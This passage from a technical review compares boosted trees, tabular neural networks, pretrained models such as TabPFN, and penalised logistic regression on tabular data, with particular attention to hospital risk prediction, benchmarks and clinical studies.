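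Light smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree models but barely affected the networks, which had apparently made little use of the detail it erased. This supports the explanation that the outcome often changes abruptly along a column and that networks tend to learn functions that are too smooth. A tree can place a step anywhere with one cut, whereas a network needs large weights to produce a steep slope, and training reaches them slowly. On two columns of the electricity data, a random forest with default settings was 85% accurate and a plain network 80%. The forest had learned abrupt changes along the date column that the network had missed. According to Grinsztajn and colleagues, settings that let a network learn such patterns exist but are hard to find. Smoothing works poorly with many columns, so the team kept only the five most important ones in each table. The experiment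 therefore doesn't test the effect of detail spread over hundreds of weak columns.

**Removing and adding columns.** The team ranked the columns by random forest importance and removed the least important first. Boosted trees lost little accuracy until more than half the columns were gone. Boosted trees trained on only the removed columns predicted poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative and not just duplicates of better ones. Removing them narrowed the gap between ResNet and the other models, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

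A tree ignores most noise columns because splitting on them brings little gain. ResNet has no such mechanism, and its performance fell more than twice as much as any other model's when the team added noise columns. But FT-Transformer handled them as well as the trees did. Sensitivity to irrelevant columns is therefore a weakness of plain networks and ResNets, not of neural networks in general, and it doesn't explain why FT-Transformer still performed worse than the trees.

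### Rotation, with two columns

The last experiment applied the same random rotation to the training and test data. Each new column is a mixture of the old ones, but the distances between rows stay the same.

The four invented patients below show how rotation affects a tree. The two with a creatinine above 2.0 mg/dL have the event. We put age and creatinine on one scale by subtracting a mean (65 years and 1.2 mg/dL) and dividing by a standard deviation (15 years and 0.8 mg/dL), and call the results a and c. A 45-degree rotation then replaces a and c with two mixtures of them.

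| Patient | Age | Creatinine | a | c | (a + c) / √2 | (c − a) / √2 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.2 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 1.59 | yes |
| 2 | 80 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 0.18 | yes |
| 3 | 50 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.18 | 1.24 | no |
| 4 | 80 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.24 | −0.18 | no |

In the original table, one cut at a creatinine of 2.0 separates the patients perfectly. After the rotation, no single cut works, because the outcomes run no, yes, no, yes when the patients are sorted by either mixture. The tree needs two cuts for these four patients. With thousands of patients, the boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of small cuts, each based on fewer patients.

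The creatinine values can still be recovered from the rotated table, since adding the two mixtures and dividing by √2 gives c. But nothing in the table marks that combination as a measurement, and a tree that splits on one column at a time can split on creatinine only if creatinine has its own column.

A plain network learns to make the same predictions, on average, from the rotated table as from the original, a property called rotation invariance. Its first layer takes weighted sums of the columns, so it can put equal weights on the two mixtures to recover creatinine as easily as it can put all the weight on creatinine in the original table. Its random starting weights are also equally likely to point in any direction. In the experiment, rotation barely reduced ResNet's performance, but it reduced the tree models' performance so much that both networks outperformed them. FT-Transformer,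 which handles each column separately at first, is not rotation invariant, and its performance dropped more than ResNet's but less than the tree models'.

Rotation invariance also helps explain the damage from irrelevant columns. Suppose only creatinine matters in a table of 1,000 columns. A tree has to pick that one column. A rotation-invariant method treats single columns and mixtures of columns alike, so it has to learn from the data that the other 999 weights should be close to zero. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of training cases such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Their own results fit this account, because rotation did less damage when they first removed the less important half of the columns.

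### How far this carries over to patient records

None of the altered tables came from a hospital, so applying these explanations to patient records is an inference. The accuracy benchmark did include one table of American hospital data, Diabetes130US, but with only seven columns.

Risk may plausibly change abruptly in hospital data because staff act on thresholds. If a ward sends patients to intensive care once their lactate passes 4, the recorded outcome jumps at 4 even if the illness worsens gradually. The hour of a blood draw, which was linked to survival at the two Boston hospitals, could have a similar effect. Other relationships, such as the one between age and risk of death, are mostly smooth, so a tree's steps bring no advantage there.

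The finding about irrelevant columns probably transfers best to hospital tables, because most of their hundreds of diagnosis codes have little to do with any one outcome. Still, the noise columns in the experiment held a random number in every row, whereas a code column is nearly all zeros. Hospital tables also have many columns that repeat similar information, which is a different problem from noise. The intensive-care table with 1,587 columns, for example, had five summaries of each measurement. The benchmark's limit of 500 columns would have excluded that table.

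Age, creatinine and pulse each have their own meaning, as do the columns in the benchmark. Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce the number of columns, rotates the data by replacing the columns with mixtures of them, then discards some of the mixtures. The experiment suggests that a team using boosted trees should avoid that step.

The benchmark also left out much of what makes patient records unusual. Its datasets had no missing values, so it could not test whether a model uses the absence of a test result, such as a lactate that nobody ordered. Its classes were equal in size, whereas only 0.6% of the Duke rows were followed by an event. It scored classification by accuracy, which does not measure calibration. Grinsztajn and colleagues list missing data and the quality of predicted probabilities among the topics for later work.

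### A reply from 176 datasets

In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) replied that the debate over trees versus networks gets too much attention. They ran 19 algorithms, with up to 30 settings each, on 176 classification datasets of 32 to about a million rows. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost improved the result by more than the difference between the best boosted trees and the best network, both at default settings.

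Nearly every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on another. The team also counted the datasets on which each family had a model within 1% of the top of the normalised accuracy scale. The counts were broadly similar for boosted trees, networks and simpler methods such as logistic regression, with boosted trees somewhat ahead. Under a stricter limit of 0.01%, boosted trees were the only family with a model within the limit on most datasets, though few users would notice such a small difference.

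The table shows some of the results for the 98 datasets on which nearly all the algorithms ran without trouble. Training times are medians.

| Algorithm | Mean rank out of 19 | Training time per 1,000 rows, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 2.08 |
| XGBoost | 6.87 | 0.37 |
| ResNet | 7.65 | 9.34 |
| FT-Transformer | 8.14 | 18.40 |
| Random forest | 8.26 | 0.24 |
| LightGBM | 8.46 | 0.34 |
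| Linear model | 12.18 | 0.03 |

TabPFN, an early pretrained network, came second, just behind CatBoost. LightGBM surprisingly ranked below two ordinary networks, partly because of the small datasets. On the 57 datasets with at most 1,250 rows, LightGBM's mean rank was 10.0. Of all the dataset properties the team examined, size was most strongly associated with LightGBM's relative performance, which improved on larger datasets. This fits the warning that leaf-wise trees overfit when data are scarce.

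McElfresh and colleagues found that boosted trees did best on large datasets, on datasets with many rows per column, and on "irregular" ones, whose columns have skewed or heavy-tailed distributions or differ widely from one another in these respects. The smoothing experiment instead concerned abrupt changes in the relation between the columns and the outcome. Boosted trees also tended to do better when one class was much rarer than the other. Troponin values, rare events and the 870,869 rows at Duke all fit this description, so although McElfresh and colleagues play down the general contest between trees and neural networks, their results give some support to boosted trees in hospitals. That support is modest because the findings are correlations across public datasets, and even the correlation between dataset size and LightGBM's performance was only about 0.3.

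The two papers disagree about how dataset size affects the gap between trees and networks. When Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the limit on training rows from 10,000 to 50,000, the gap seemed to shrink in some cases. Their comparison is better controlled because it uses the same datasets at both sizes, but it covers only a few. McElfresh and colleagues compared different datasets, and the large ones may differ from the small ones in ways other than size. Neither result settles what happens with a million patient rows.

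The studies disagree about the gap partly because they chose different datasets. The 2022 benchmark deliberately excluded tables on which a simple model did nearly as well as a complex one, and the larger study kept them. McElfresh and colleagues also published a list of the 36 hardest datasets in their collection. One or another of the three boosted-tree programs came first on 23 of these, even though the team deliberately included datasets on which boosted trees did badly. A hospital team can't know in advance which kind of table it has. McElfresh and colleagues advise trying simple methods first and then a lightly tuned CatBoost, which takes little effort either way.

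### Networks designed for tables

Later networks reduced several of these weaknesses. *Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024) introduced RealMLP, a plain network with a series of improvements. RealMLP passes each numeric column through its own small network, which ends the rotation invariance. These small networks use periodic functions, which make rapid changes easier to learn. RealMLP also multiplies each column by a learned factor, so training can reduce the influence of irrelevant columns.

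RealMLP deals with skewed columns by subtracting the median, dividing by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) and applying this function:

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²)

Values near the median hardly change, and every result lies between −3 and 3. A troponin value 10 interquartile ranges above the median becomes 2.87, and one 100 ranges above becomes 3.00. Extreme values can therefore no longer dominate training, but the network can hardly distinguish very high values, much as a tree can't distinguish values above its highest split.

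The team chose the default settings on 118 datasets and tested them on 90 others. RealMLP had a lower average error than boosted trees on both collections. On the 2022 benchmark it was still worse than CatBoost at classification and about equal at predicting quantities. Scoring by AUROC instead of accuracy, as most clinical studies do, shifted the comparison in favour of boosted trees. The team again removed all rows with missing numbers, so the results do not cover tables with blank laboratory values.

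RealMLP uses label smoothing by default, which needs particular care in medicine. Label smoothing trains the network towards 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, which can help accuracy. But if a patient's true risk is 0.6%, the prediction that best fits these targets is about 5.5%, roughly nine times too high. Holzmüller and colleagues report that label smoothing can also harm the AUROC, and they tested versions without it. A hospital team would have to switch it off or correct the probabilities afterwards.

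TabM, which researchers at Yandex published later in 2024, is based on an idea from boosted trees and random forests, which combine many models. By default, it trains 32 small networks together and averages their predictions. The networks share most of their weights to save computing time. In its developers' tests, TabM did better on average than earlier neural networks for tabular data. Grinsztajn and colleagues had argued that the trees themselves mattered more than the combining, but TabM's results suggest that combining was also part of the trees' advantage.

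Since the two families make different mistakes, a team can also combine them. Holzmüller and colleagues found that a weighted combination of boosted trees and a network usually reduced the error by up to 3% compared with picking the single best model. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had obtained a consistent result with older networks.

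## TabPFN and other pretrained models for tables

LightGBM, RealMLP and TabM learn each task only from the table at hand. TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), now developed by Prior Labs, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated tables that can predict from a new table without any fitting. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested its second version on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it classified cases better than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

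### Learning from simulated tables

Pretraining repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a random rule that links a set of columns to an outcome.
2. It generates a table from this rule and hides the outcomes of some rows.
3. The network takes in the whole table and gives a probability for each hidden outcome.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log-loss on the hidden outcomes, and the program draws a new rule.

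Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, write the quantity that training minimises as the average of −log q(y | x, D). Here D is the table with known outcomes, x is a row whose outcome y is hidden, and q is the network's probability for y. The average is lowest when q equals the true share of events among all simulated cases with the same D and x. In Bayesian terms, this share is:

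p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, r) × p(r | D)

The sum is over every rule r that the program can draw. The weight of a rule, p(r | D), is proportional to how often the program draws that rule times the probability of the outcomes in D under it.

Of the eight invented patients in the LightGBM example, the five with a lactate of at most 2.2 stayed well, and two of the three above 2.2 deteriorated. Suppose the program knows only two rules and draws each half the time.

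| | Rule A: lactate is irrelevant | Rule B: lactate matters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with lactate up to 2.2 | 25% | 10% |
| Risk with lactate above 2.2 | 25% | 50% |
| Probability of the eight outcomes | 0.75⁶ × 0.25² = 0.011 | 0.9⁵ × 0.5³ = 0.074 |
| Weight given the table | 13% | 87% |

A new patient with a high lactate has a predicted risk of 0.13 × 25% + 0.87 × 50%, or 47%. A patient with a low lactate has a predicted risk of 12%. Boosted trees that kept repeating the same cut would approach 67% and zero, respectively. The Bayesian predictions stay within the range of risks in the simulated rules. None of these rules has a risk of zero, so five healthy patients cannot bring the prediction down to zero.

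TabPFN's simulations contain far too many rules to go through one by one, so the network learns to approximate the result of the sum directly. But if hospital data follow patterns that the simulated tables lack, such as doctors ordering a test only when a patient worries them, the weights can go to the wrong rules. The predicted probabilities therefore need to be checked separately on patient data.

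### From a patient table to a prediction

To use TabPFN, a hospital gives it a training table that includes patient outcomes, along with the rows for new patients. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the September 2026 version, describes how the model processes these inputs.

The network first converts each cell into a list of numbers that reflects the standardised value, its rank among the training values in the same column, and whether the cell was blank. Mrs Keller's missing lactate would become the column's mean plus a marker that it was missing, so the network can still use the fact that it was missing. Replacing a column with its logarithm doesn't change the ranks, which gives the network a property that boosted trees also have. Sine and cosine functions of the values help it pick up small differences, much as the periodic functions in RealMLP do.

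Next, the network condenses each row into a single longer list. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention calculates how relevant every training row is to a given row and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. The last step applies attention to the training outcomes, roughly like a vote weighted by each patient's relevance. By default, TabPFN-3.5 does this for eight rearranged versions of the table and combines the results.

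TabPFN has no fitting stage, but it needs the training table, or stored intermediate results computed from it, for every prediction. LightGBM needs the table only to build its trees. With TabPFN, a hospital can update the model by replacing old patients in the table with recent ones, but it can't share a working model without also sharing patient data or something derived from it.

### From a thousand rows to a million

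Attention compares rows with one another, so ten times as many training rows can require a hundred times as many comparisons, which limited the first versions to small tables. The table lists the limits that Prior Labs gives for each version and the number of adjustable weights in its classification model.

| Version | Year | Training rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
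| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-2.6 has the same size limits as 2.5. The intensive-care table with 1,587 columns first fitted within TabPFN's limits in 2025, and Duke's 870,869 rows first fitted in 2026. The limits grew partly because the design changed. TabPFN v2 kept a separate vector for every cell and applied attention both between columns and between rows, whereas TabPFN-3 condenses each row first.

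Several other groups have built models of this kind. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) introduced *TabICLv2*, which handles a million rows in less than 50 GB of graphics processor (GPU) memory, and published their table simulator with it. Google Research's TabFM was also trained on simulated tables and is far larger, with about 1.6 billion weights. Mitra was trained on a mix of several kinds of simulated tables, and TabDPT on real ones.

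### General benchmarks

TabArena, which Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues launched in 2025, is a public leaderboard with 51 datasets. It rates methods by Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. By early 2026, according to Qu and colleagues, pretrained models had displaced boosted trees at the top of such benchmarks. TabICLv2, without any tuning, beat the previous best method, a version of TabPFN-2.5 that used extra training on real tables, careful tuning and a combination of several models.

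Prior Labs reported that, in September 2026, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a pretrained model with default settings or an AutoML system, which automatically trains and combines many models. Boosted trees can be part of an AutoML system, but none ranked in the top ten on their own. TabPFN-3.5 led TabFM by 84 points and the AutoML system AutoGluon by 130. These leads correspond to winning about 62% and 68% of direct comparisons.

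TabArena uses random splits, which suit only some applications. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces BeyondArena, a harder benchmark with 142 datasets selected from 1,128. IID means "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption behind a random split. The datasets have from 100 to a million training rows. Some require a split by time, and others require a grouped split, which keeps all rows from one source on the same side of the split, as in external validation at an unseen hospital.

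The study compared three pretrained models with eight conventional ones, including LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost, RealMLP and TabM. It tried 25 random settings for each conventional model and combined the results, but ran the pretrained models as supplied. The pretrained models did significantly better than all the conventional ones on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They did best on tables of up to 10,000 rows and on random splits.

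On the remaining 42 datasets, conventional models clearly won. The team related the rank of the best pretrained model to the properties of each dataset and found that only two significantly worsened it: more than 100,000 training rows and a grouped split. Dataset size may explain why pretrained models had also seemed weak on splits by time, since 57% of the datasets split that way had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others.

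The team did not run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT on the largest tables and used the score of a default random forest instead, which might have exaggerated the gap. But it did run TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 on these tables, and both also fell far behind. Four members of the team work with Prior Labs and two helped create TabICLv2, so the result goes against the team's interests, which makes it more credible.

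The result for grouped data is less certain. In tasks such as predicting for an unseen hospital, the benchmark removed the column that identifies the group because conventional models can overfit to it, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better with the column included.

TabPFN-3.5 reduced both weaknesses. Prior Labs added simulated tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows, and the new version ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned conventional neural networks still scored highest on grouped, temporal and large datasets, ahead of both TabPFN-3.5 and boosted trees. On datasets with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal tasks. However, Prior Labs gave its own models the group column in tasks like the unseen hospital, so the models there were not compared under quite the same conditions.

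### Clinical comparisons

Boosted trees have done better against pretrained models on clinical data. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve yes-or-no tasks, including survival after bowel cancer, the spread of liver cancer and the diagnosis of a rare heart disease. The tasks covered between 788 and 139,528 patients, and the team cut the largest tables to 100,000 rows.

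TabPFN had a higher AUROC than the best of the established methods in two of the twelve tasks and a lower one in ten. Most of the differences were smaller than 0.02. LightGBM was the best established method in six tasks, and other boosted trees were best in five. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best established method, even though TabPFN ran on a powerful GPU and the established methods ran on CPUs.

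This count makes TabPFN look worse than it is. For each task, the team compared it with whichever of twelve other methods had the highest AUROC, and that method may have come first partly by luck. The team also used one fixed test set per task and resampled only the training patients, so its confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from which patients ended up in the test set. Eight of the tasks came from cancer registries, whose tables have little in common with twelve hours of ward measurements, and five of those eight used the same Brazilian registry. Still, TabPFN clearly had no general advantage here. Of the 21 earlier clinical comparisons that Shaktah and colleagues list, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods, and seven had mixed results.

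*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) uses hospital records more directly. It examines how many layers can be removed from pretrained models, with tuned boosted trees as a reference. The models predicted death in two datasets: MIMIC-III, which contains intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, and eICU, which contains records from more than 200 American hospitals. The figures are AUROCs for the models with no layers removed, averaged over three random splits.

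| Dataset | Rows | XGBoost | LightGBM | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| Seriously ill patients (SUPPORT2) | 9,105 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| MIMIC-III | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.811 |
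| eICU | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

The pretrained models did better on the three small datasets, and the boosted trees did better on the two large ones. But the pretrained models were capped at 3,000 training rows. The MIMIC-III training set had about 18,000 rows (68% of the dataset), so XGBoost had six times as much data if it used all of them. On public datasets large enough for the cap to matter, the pretrained models scored 0.007 to 0.029 below their TabArena results, compared with 0.004 to 0.012 below on smaller datasets. The cap could therefore explain much of TabPFN-3's 0.027 deficit on MIMIC-III.

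Cannistraci and Vogt also switched off the usual averaging over several versions of the table for TabPFN-3 and TabFM, but this mattered much less. Switching it back on raised the average AUROC across the clinical datasets by only 0.002 for TabPFN-3 and 0.001 for TabFM.

Pham and colleagues varied the amount of data in their April 2026 benchmark, which covered 12 small and medium clinical datasets, infections in two intensive-care databases, and a private Irish hospital cohort. They used TabPFN v2 and tuned the conventional models with 30 trials each. With 1,000 intensive-care patients, the pretrained models did best. Beyond about 10,000, conventional neural networks matched or overtook several of them. Boosted trees and two networks that select columns rose relative to the pretrained models in the average rankings for the two large databases.

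A table of that size did not fit into TabPFN v2, so some of the models used only the 1,024 training patients most similar to each new one. Similarity is hard to measure across hundreds of columns, most of which are barely related to a given infection. The event is also rare, so few of the selected patients had it. Pham and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network, called AWARE, to give more weight to useful columns and to place patients with the same outcome close together. With AWARE, TabDPT's average rank on the large databases improved from 8.6 to 1.8, ahead of the boosted trees. However, the hospital has to train AWARE for every outcome, which removes much of the convenience of a pretrained model.

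Two other comparisons from 2026 found no single best model. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* covered eight hospital datasets, some with only about 300 patients, and placed TabPFN and the best boosted trees, especially CatBoost, in the top group. Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, tested TabPFN-2.6 and an earlier version of TabICL on seven tasks. The pretrained models ranked best on emergency-department records from Boston, and XGBoost ranked best on eICU. Brima and Atemkeng scored the predicted categories rather than the ranking of patients, so their results are not directly comparable with the AUROCs above.

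### Why clinical results may differ

The first likely reason is the size of hospital tables, which often have far more rows than the datasets on which pretrained models do best. Researchers have often had to drop rows, whereas boosted trees keep benefiting from additional patients. But size can't be the whole explanation, because pretrained models did better on the emergency-department database, which has about twice as many stays as eICU.

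Shortening a table does more harm when events are rare. At the Duke rate of 0.6%, a sample of 3,000 rows contains about 18 events, while the full table has more than 5,000. But boosted trees don't necessarily handle rare events better when every model has the same data. Pham and colleagues fixed the training set at 10,000 rows and reduced the share of events. Once patients without the event outnumbered those with it by more than 50 to 1, the performance of the best conventional non-neural model fell more sharply than that of the best conventional neural network. The pretrained models that selected similar patients performed fairly well until the ratio reached about 200 to 1, or about 50 events.

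Another possible reason is that the same patient can appear in several rows. Successive rows from one patient are very similar, and a model that treats them as separate patients overestimates the amount of evidence. In the example with two rules, entering each of the eight patients twice would raise the weight of Rule B from 87% to 98%, although the duplicates add no information about lactate. Boosted trees have a related problem, but the analyst can limit it with a larger minimum leaf size. The grouped simulations in TabPFN-3.5 may help, but none of these clinical studies tested that.

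The clinical studies that specify a TabPFN version used v2, 2.5, 2.6 or a restricted TabPFN-3, all older than the version that now leads the general benchmarks. Data preparation may also have hidden differences between the methods. Pham and colleagues filled missing numbers with the column's mean in their smaller datasets, and Cannistraci and Vogt did the equivalent. This removes information about which tests were not ordered, which boosted trees and recent versions of TabPFN can otherwise use. A fair test would give TabPFN-3.5 and tuned boosted trees the same full hospital table, leave missing values blank, and split the data by patient or hospital.

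### Running one in a hospital

TabPFN can run on ordinary processors, as LightGBM does, but Shaktah and colleagues found it much slower without a GPU. Prior Labs measured the speed of TabPFN-3.5 on a GPU with 96 GB of memory. Above about 128,000 training rows, doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the computing time. The system can do most of this work once and store the results, after which a prediction for one patient takes well under a second, which is fast enough for a score that nurses read twice a day.

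Smaller versions of these models run faster. TabPFN-3.5-Fast is up to six times as fast as the main model, with a small loss of accuracy, and up to 140 times as fast as TabFM. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced 23 of the 24 transformer layers in TabPFN-3 with a single linear calculation. On MIMIC-III, this made predictions from stored results 2.4 times as fast and cut memory use to a sixth, while AUROC fell by 0.009. However, at a fixed alert threshold, the percentage of patients who died that the model correctly identified fell by about five points, so a hospital would have to choose a new threshold.

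The licence for TabPFN-3.5 may be a bigger obstacle than the hardware. LightGBM is free to use in a live system. Prior Labs publishes the code of TabPFN-3.5 under an open licence, but the terms for the trained weights allow only research, testing and internal evaluation, and prohibit commercial or production use of the model and its outputs. A hospital could test the model on its old records at no charge, but would need a commercial licence before showing the scores to ward staff. Prior Labs offers an online service, a private cloud and installation on the customer's own servers. The online service would require the hospital to send patient data to an outside company.

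These drawbacks are easiest to accept for small tables, such as a few hundred patients with an uncommon disease. At that size, pretrained models have their clearest advantage and need only modest computing power, while a boosted model has too few patients to learn from. A hospital with hundreds of thousands of rows has less to gain from a pretrained model and would need more computing power to run it.

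## Readmission in 38 Japanese hospitals: boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network

Boosted trees are worth their extra complexity only if they predict better than logistic regression, which is easier to run and explain. Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models*, tested whether they do, using 457,587 discharges from 38 Japanese hospitals. Their models predicted at discharge whether a patient would have an unplanned readmission to the same hospital within 30 days.

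The team compared boosted trees (from the H2O software, not LightGBM), a random forest, a neural network with several layers, and a penalised logistic regression. It trained them on 339,513 discharges from 2015 to 2017, of which 6.8% led to a readmission, and tested them on 118,074 discharges from 2018, of which 6.4% did.

The team built six tables by varying how common a code had to be to get a column and by including or leaving out ten routine blood tests. Every table had a few basic columns, such as age, sex, the number of hospital stays in the past year, and whether the patient went home or to a nursing home. The rest were mostly yes-or-no columns for diagnoses, operations, procedures and drugs. Doctors recorded the diagnoses at discharge, when the prediction was made, so codes from the current stay did not give the model later information, as they would have for Mrs Keller.

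| Codes included | Columns without blood tests | Columns with blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Present in at least 5% of patients | 102 | 112 |
| Present in at least 1% of patients | 296 | 306 |
| Present in at least 10 patients | 1,533 | 1,543 |

### How the penalty works

An ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the log-loss on the training patients. With 1,543 columns, it can give large weights to rare codes that coincided with a few readmissions by chance. The LASSO, the penalty in the Japanese study, minimises this sum instead:

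log-loss + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

A yes-or-no column's weight stays at exactly zero unless patients with that code had at least λ more, or λ fewer, readmissions than the rest of the model predicts. Suppose λ is 20. If the rest of the model predicts 68 readmissions among 1,000 patients with a code and 100 occur, the excess is 32, so the code gets a nonzero weight. If three of ten patients with a rarer code are readmitted, the excess is only about two, so its weight stays at zero.

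Iwagami and colleagues say that an earlier Californian study by Jamei and colleagues probably fitted its logistic regression without a penalty. With 100 columns, the regression had an AUROC of 0.72 and a neural network 0.76. With 1,667 columns, the network's AUROC rose to 0.78 and the regression's fell to 0.66. Comparing a more complex model with an unpenalised regression can therefore greatly exaggerate the complex model's benefit.

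### A lead that shrank

The table shows the AUROCs on the 2018 discharges for the smallest and largest versions of the data.

| Method | 102 columns | 1,543 columns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.740 | 0.764 | 0.024 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.017 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.720 | 0.755 | 0.035 |
| Neural network | 0.664 | 0.720 | 0.056 |

On all six tables, boosted trees did better than logistic regression and the neural network came last. The lead of boosted trees over the regression fell from 0.020 to 0.009 as columns and blood tests were added, although the team had expected the advantage of machine learning to grow.

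The 95% confidence intervals of the two models overlap on the largest table (0.758 to 0.769 and 0.749 to 0.761), but the difference could still be real because both models scored the same patients. A test that accounts for this gave a p-value below 0.001 on every table. The test treats all discharges as independent, which they are not, but the same model's lead on all six tables also suggests a small, real advantage.

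The gap probably shrank because the columns the team added were yes-or-no. A tree can split such a column in only one place, and a single regression weight can represent the same difference. Fitting steps and curves could help the trees only with age and the ten blood tests. Any other advantage had to come from interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another. The added codes may also have made some interactions unnecessary. For example, a code for dialysis identifies patients whom a tree might otherwise have to find by combining a kidney diagnosis with a high creatinine.

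Boosted trees tended to predict an average risk closer to the observed average, while logistic regression tended to have a calibration slope closer to 1, so neither was clearly better calibrated. Their Brier scores were similar. On the largest table, all four methods were well calibrated for low-risk patients. At higher risks, boosted trees and logistic regression predicted too many readmissions, while the random forest and the neural network predicted too few.

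The falling readmission rate may explain part of the overestimation. At the earlier rate of 6.8%, the 2018 discharges would have led to about 8,040 readmissions, but only 7,507 occurred.

The split by year tests the models on later stays at the same hospitals. Some patients probably appear in both periods, since each stay counted separately. The study cannot show how the models would perform at a new hospital, because the data supplier had removed the hospital identifiers. The team also excluded stays that lacked any of the ten blood tests, so the boosted trees' ability to handle missing values gave them no advantage. Vital signs, which might have given the trees more curves and thresholds to learn, were not in the database.

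### The 2019 review

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reached a more negative conclusion in the best-known review of the question, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They collected 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared machine learning with logistic regression, penalized or not. They checked 282 comparisons for five possible sources of bias, including unsound validation and giving the two methods different variables. A comparison counted as high-risk if it had any of these problems or if the reporting was too unclear to rule one out.

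The review measured differences in log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), because the AUROC cannot exceed 1. The last column below converts these differences into the AUROC machine learning would reach if logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.75.

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Mean difference (95% interval) | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

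Machine learning had a clear advantage only in the comparisons that were biased or poorly reported. In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or potentially biased for at least one method, often because the researchers had tuned the model or selected variables on all the data. Fifty-six studies did not address calibration.

The review doesn't contradict the Japanese result, though. On the review's scale, boosted trees in Japan led by 0.10 on the smallest table and 0.05 on the largest, both well within the interval for the low-risk comparisons. The review also provides little evidence about boosted trees in particular. The most common methods in it were single trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier), and 22 of the 26 neural-network studies used only one hidden layer.

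Defenders of machine learning say it works best on large datasets, which most of these studies did not have. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate variables and eight events per variable. The seven studies with more than 100 variables made 23 comparisons, with a median AUROC difference of only −0.005. Christodoulou and colleagues rated all 23 at high risk of bias, so these comparisons do little to settle whether machine learning does better on large datasets.

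The Japanese study is a better test of this reply because its training data include 23,108 readmissions, about 15 for each column of the largest table. It supports the claim that boosted trees can beat regression on large datasets, but not the claim that adding columns increases their advantage.

Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that signal strength may matter more. Machine learning does well at tasks such as reading handwriting, where the input nearly determines the answer. A discharge record leaves out much of what decides whether a patient returns, such as events at home, so a flexible model has more noise to fit by mistake.

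### Two tests on standardised records

The OMOP Common Data Model is a shared format for health records and insurance claims that lets researchers run the same analysis on many databases. *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records* (Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek, 2023) uses this format to compare a LASSO regression and XGBoost with four neural networks on records from Dutch general practices. The models predicted death within 30 days of a visit (3.8 million visits), readmission within 30 days (207,000 hospital stays) and dementia within five years (287,000 patients). The table gives the AUROC and then the area under the precision-recall curve for the regression, XGBoost and the two best networks.

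| Method | Death | Readmission | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.920 / 0.338 | 0.670 / 0.180 | 0.875 / 0.118 |
| XGBoost | 0.938 / 0.379 | 0.675 / 0.184 | 0.872 / 0.116 |
| Transformer | 0.941 / 0.378 | 0.671 / 0.177 | 0.870 / 0.100 |
| SARD | 0.945 / 0.411 | 0.681 / 0.185 | 0.874 / 0.113 |

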